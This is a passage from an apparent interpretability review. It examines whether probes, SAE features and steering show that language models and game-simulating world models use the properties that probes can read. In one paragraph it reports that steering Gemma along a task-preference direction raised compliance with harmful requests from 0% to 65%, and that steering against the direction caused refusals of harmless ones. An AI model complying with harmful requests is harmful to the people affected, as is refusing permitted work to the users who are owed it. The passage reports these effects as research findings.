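Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Both models did worse than Llama on the first task but had similar features, and their results on the other two tasks closely matched Llama's. These replications covered behaviour and correlations but not zeroing, so the evidence that a model uses these features comes only from Llama. Xu and colleagues later searched for "dopamine neurons" in models solving maths problems and found much weaker correlations with TD errors.

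SAE features can also help explain how a probe's direction affects a model. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth probe's direction changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 of 16,384 SAE features, chosen for both their similarity to the probe and their influence on the output, changed it on 12.1%. Removing the 16 features most similar to the probe changed it on 6.8%, and removing random features changed it on 0.7%. Similarity to a probe is therefore a poor guide to which features most affect the model's behaviour.

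### Task preferences in Gemma and Qwen

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied a value target that comes from a model's own choices. They repeatedly showed a model two tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let it choose which to do. From these choices they gave each task a utility μ, so that

Pr(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

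where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A task whose utility is higher by 1 wins about 84% of the time. They then trained ridge probes on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of a prompt containing only that task.

Such a probe might only detect topics. If a model likes maths, knowing whether a task is maths predicts its choices well. The project's first report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, tested this on Gemma by leaving one topic at a time out of the training data. The probe's correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.82. A probe of a small sentence-embedding model, which represents what a text is about, reached 0.35 on the left-out topics. The latest version of the study uses a much stronger text encoder with 8 billion parameters. The probes of Gemma and Qwen still did better, and their advantage was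 larger on left-out topics.

Gilg and colleagues also removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The new probes did almost as well as the original on the training topics, but performance on left-out topics collapsed after the first removal. Many directions can therefore predict preferences within the training topics, and testing on held-out examples from those topics would not show which of them generalises to new ones.

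Another test kept the task the same and changed the instructions. After a prompt such as "You hate cheese", changes in the probe's score for a maths problem about cheese correlated closely with changes in Gemma's choices (r = 0.86). When one sentence of a ten-sentence biography was changed to give the model a new interest, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. A probe for the task's topic alone could not do this. However, the probe could still succeed by detecting a match between the task and something the prompt praises, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

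**Transfer across personas** was partial. The researchers prompted Gemma to play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. A probe trained on one persona predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44. For every pair, the probe did better than assuming that both personas had the same preferences. But among the six characters, its predictions correlated more strongly with the training persona's preferences (0.67) than with those of the persona in use (0.43). Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71. Transfer nearly vanished when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05 in the two directions.

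For steering, the researchers added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other.

| | Gemma, first report | Gemma, latest version | Qwen, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's correlation with utilities | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Layer steered | 31 | 23 | 38 (best of six) |
| Pairs of tasks | 300, all borderline | 150 | 10 |
| Change in the probability of choosing a task | About 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

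In the first report, random directions had an average effect of −0.8 percentage points, so the 17-point shift was real, though modest. The choice of layer probably explains much of the later improvement. Steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, while the probe read preferences best between layers 26 and 35. The researchers picked layer 23 using 50 pairs that partly overlapped with the 150 test pairs, but this overlap could hardly account for an effect of 0.94.

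Steering along the same direction also controlled Gemma's choices under every persona. For the evil character, it moved the probability of choosing a task between 0.06 and 0.94. The direction therefore transferred across personas better for steering than for prediction.

The direction affects more than choices between tasks. Steering along it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and steering against it made the model refuse some harmless ones. The direction might represent something broader than preference, such as willingness to engage with whatever text the steering is applied to.

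In Qwen, a better probe score did not mean better control. Doses up to twice the length of a typical activation changed its choices by no more than 0.17. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that this may weaken steering along a single direction. The test may also have missed the right layers. Gemma's best steering layers lie between 27% and 42% of the way through the network, and the researchers tested Qwen at 25% and 50% but nowhere in between.

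Removing the preference direction from Gemma, even at layer 23, left its choices unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing random directions had a larger effect, leaving 75% to 97% unchanged, possibly because a random direction overlaps slightly with every coordinate, including any extremely large ones that the model depends on. The preference direction is not necessary for Gemma to make its choices, although it is sufficient to change them.

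The researchers also gave Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations from the end of that prompt into the original run. Copying them at all layers reversed the choice in 57% of cases. Copying one layer at a time had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect at layer 35. The probe could still read preferences after layer 35, even though changing the activations had little effect on the choice by then.

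In a smaller test, the swap reversed 84% of choices when both runs had the same tasks, and 31% when the second run had unrelated ones. The swapped activation therefore carried some information about position, something like "pick the second task", as well as a preference for a particular task. Swapping only the part along the probe's direction would show how much of the effect comes from the quantity the probe reads.

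### Ball and paddle positions in game simulators

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* makes a stronger claim, but its interventions are weaker. It studies IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that learn to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a 10-layer transformer. DIAMOND is an image generator that compresses each frame through a narrow middle stage and then expands it. The table gives R² for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout.

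| Input to the probe | Ridge probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | Not reported |
| Random model | −1.21 | Not reported |
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| DIAMOND, a late layer | −0.27 | 0.91 |

The paper's abstract describes the gain from MLP probes as marginal, at most 0.06, but that limit holds for IRIS. For DIAMOND, the gap was 0.10 between the best layers and 1.18 in the late layer. The ball's position is therefore encoded roughly linearly in some parts of DIAMOND but apparently not in all of them.

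The negative scores also suggest that some of the ridge probes overfitted. The pixels show where the ball is, but a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, more than the 8,000 frames available for training each probe. The pixel baseline is therefore too weak to show what the models added. A better baseline for IRIS is the stage that turns frames into tokens. That stage scored 0.83, so the transformer added only 0.02.

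To test whether IRIS uses what the probes read, the researcher shifted its layer-5 activations by a distance α along each probe's direction and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. The change was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For every property, the KL divergence had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the size of α, which the researcher took as confirmation that IRIS uses the representations.

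Almost any direction could produce this result. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to α², and for evenly spaced doses from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is about 0.97. The paper reports no comparison with random directions. KL divergence also doesn't measure which way the predictions changed. It would be more informative to shift the activations along the direction for the ball's horizontal position and check whether the ball moved sideways in the predicted frame. The paper reports no such interventions on DIAMOND, where the difference between linear and nonlinear probes was larger.

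### From readable to used

The studies differ mainly in how specific a change they produced and what they compared it with.

| Model and target | Effect of adding the direction | Effect of removing it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, task preference | Choices followed the steered task | Almost none | Random directions |
| Qwen, task preference | Little | Not reported | None reported |
| Llama, TD error | Not reported | Worse choices and predictions | Least correlated features |
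| IRIS, ball and paddle | Predictions changed in an unspecified way | Not reported | None reported |
| π₀.₅, task progress | None detected | Not reported | Unsteered robot |

The evidence that a model uses what the probe reads is strongest for Gemma, because its choices changed as predicted and random directions had almost no effect. Llama's TD feature affects its behaviour, but the experiments don't establish that the feature works as an error signal. The IRIS results show only that its predictions are sensitive to the directions tested.

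A linear direction was enough to control Gemma's choices, as it was for the board in Othello. None of the studies in the table tried nonlinear steering, so the failures in Qwen and π₀.₅ are not evidence that those models encode the target nonlinearly, especially since linear probes could read it from both.
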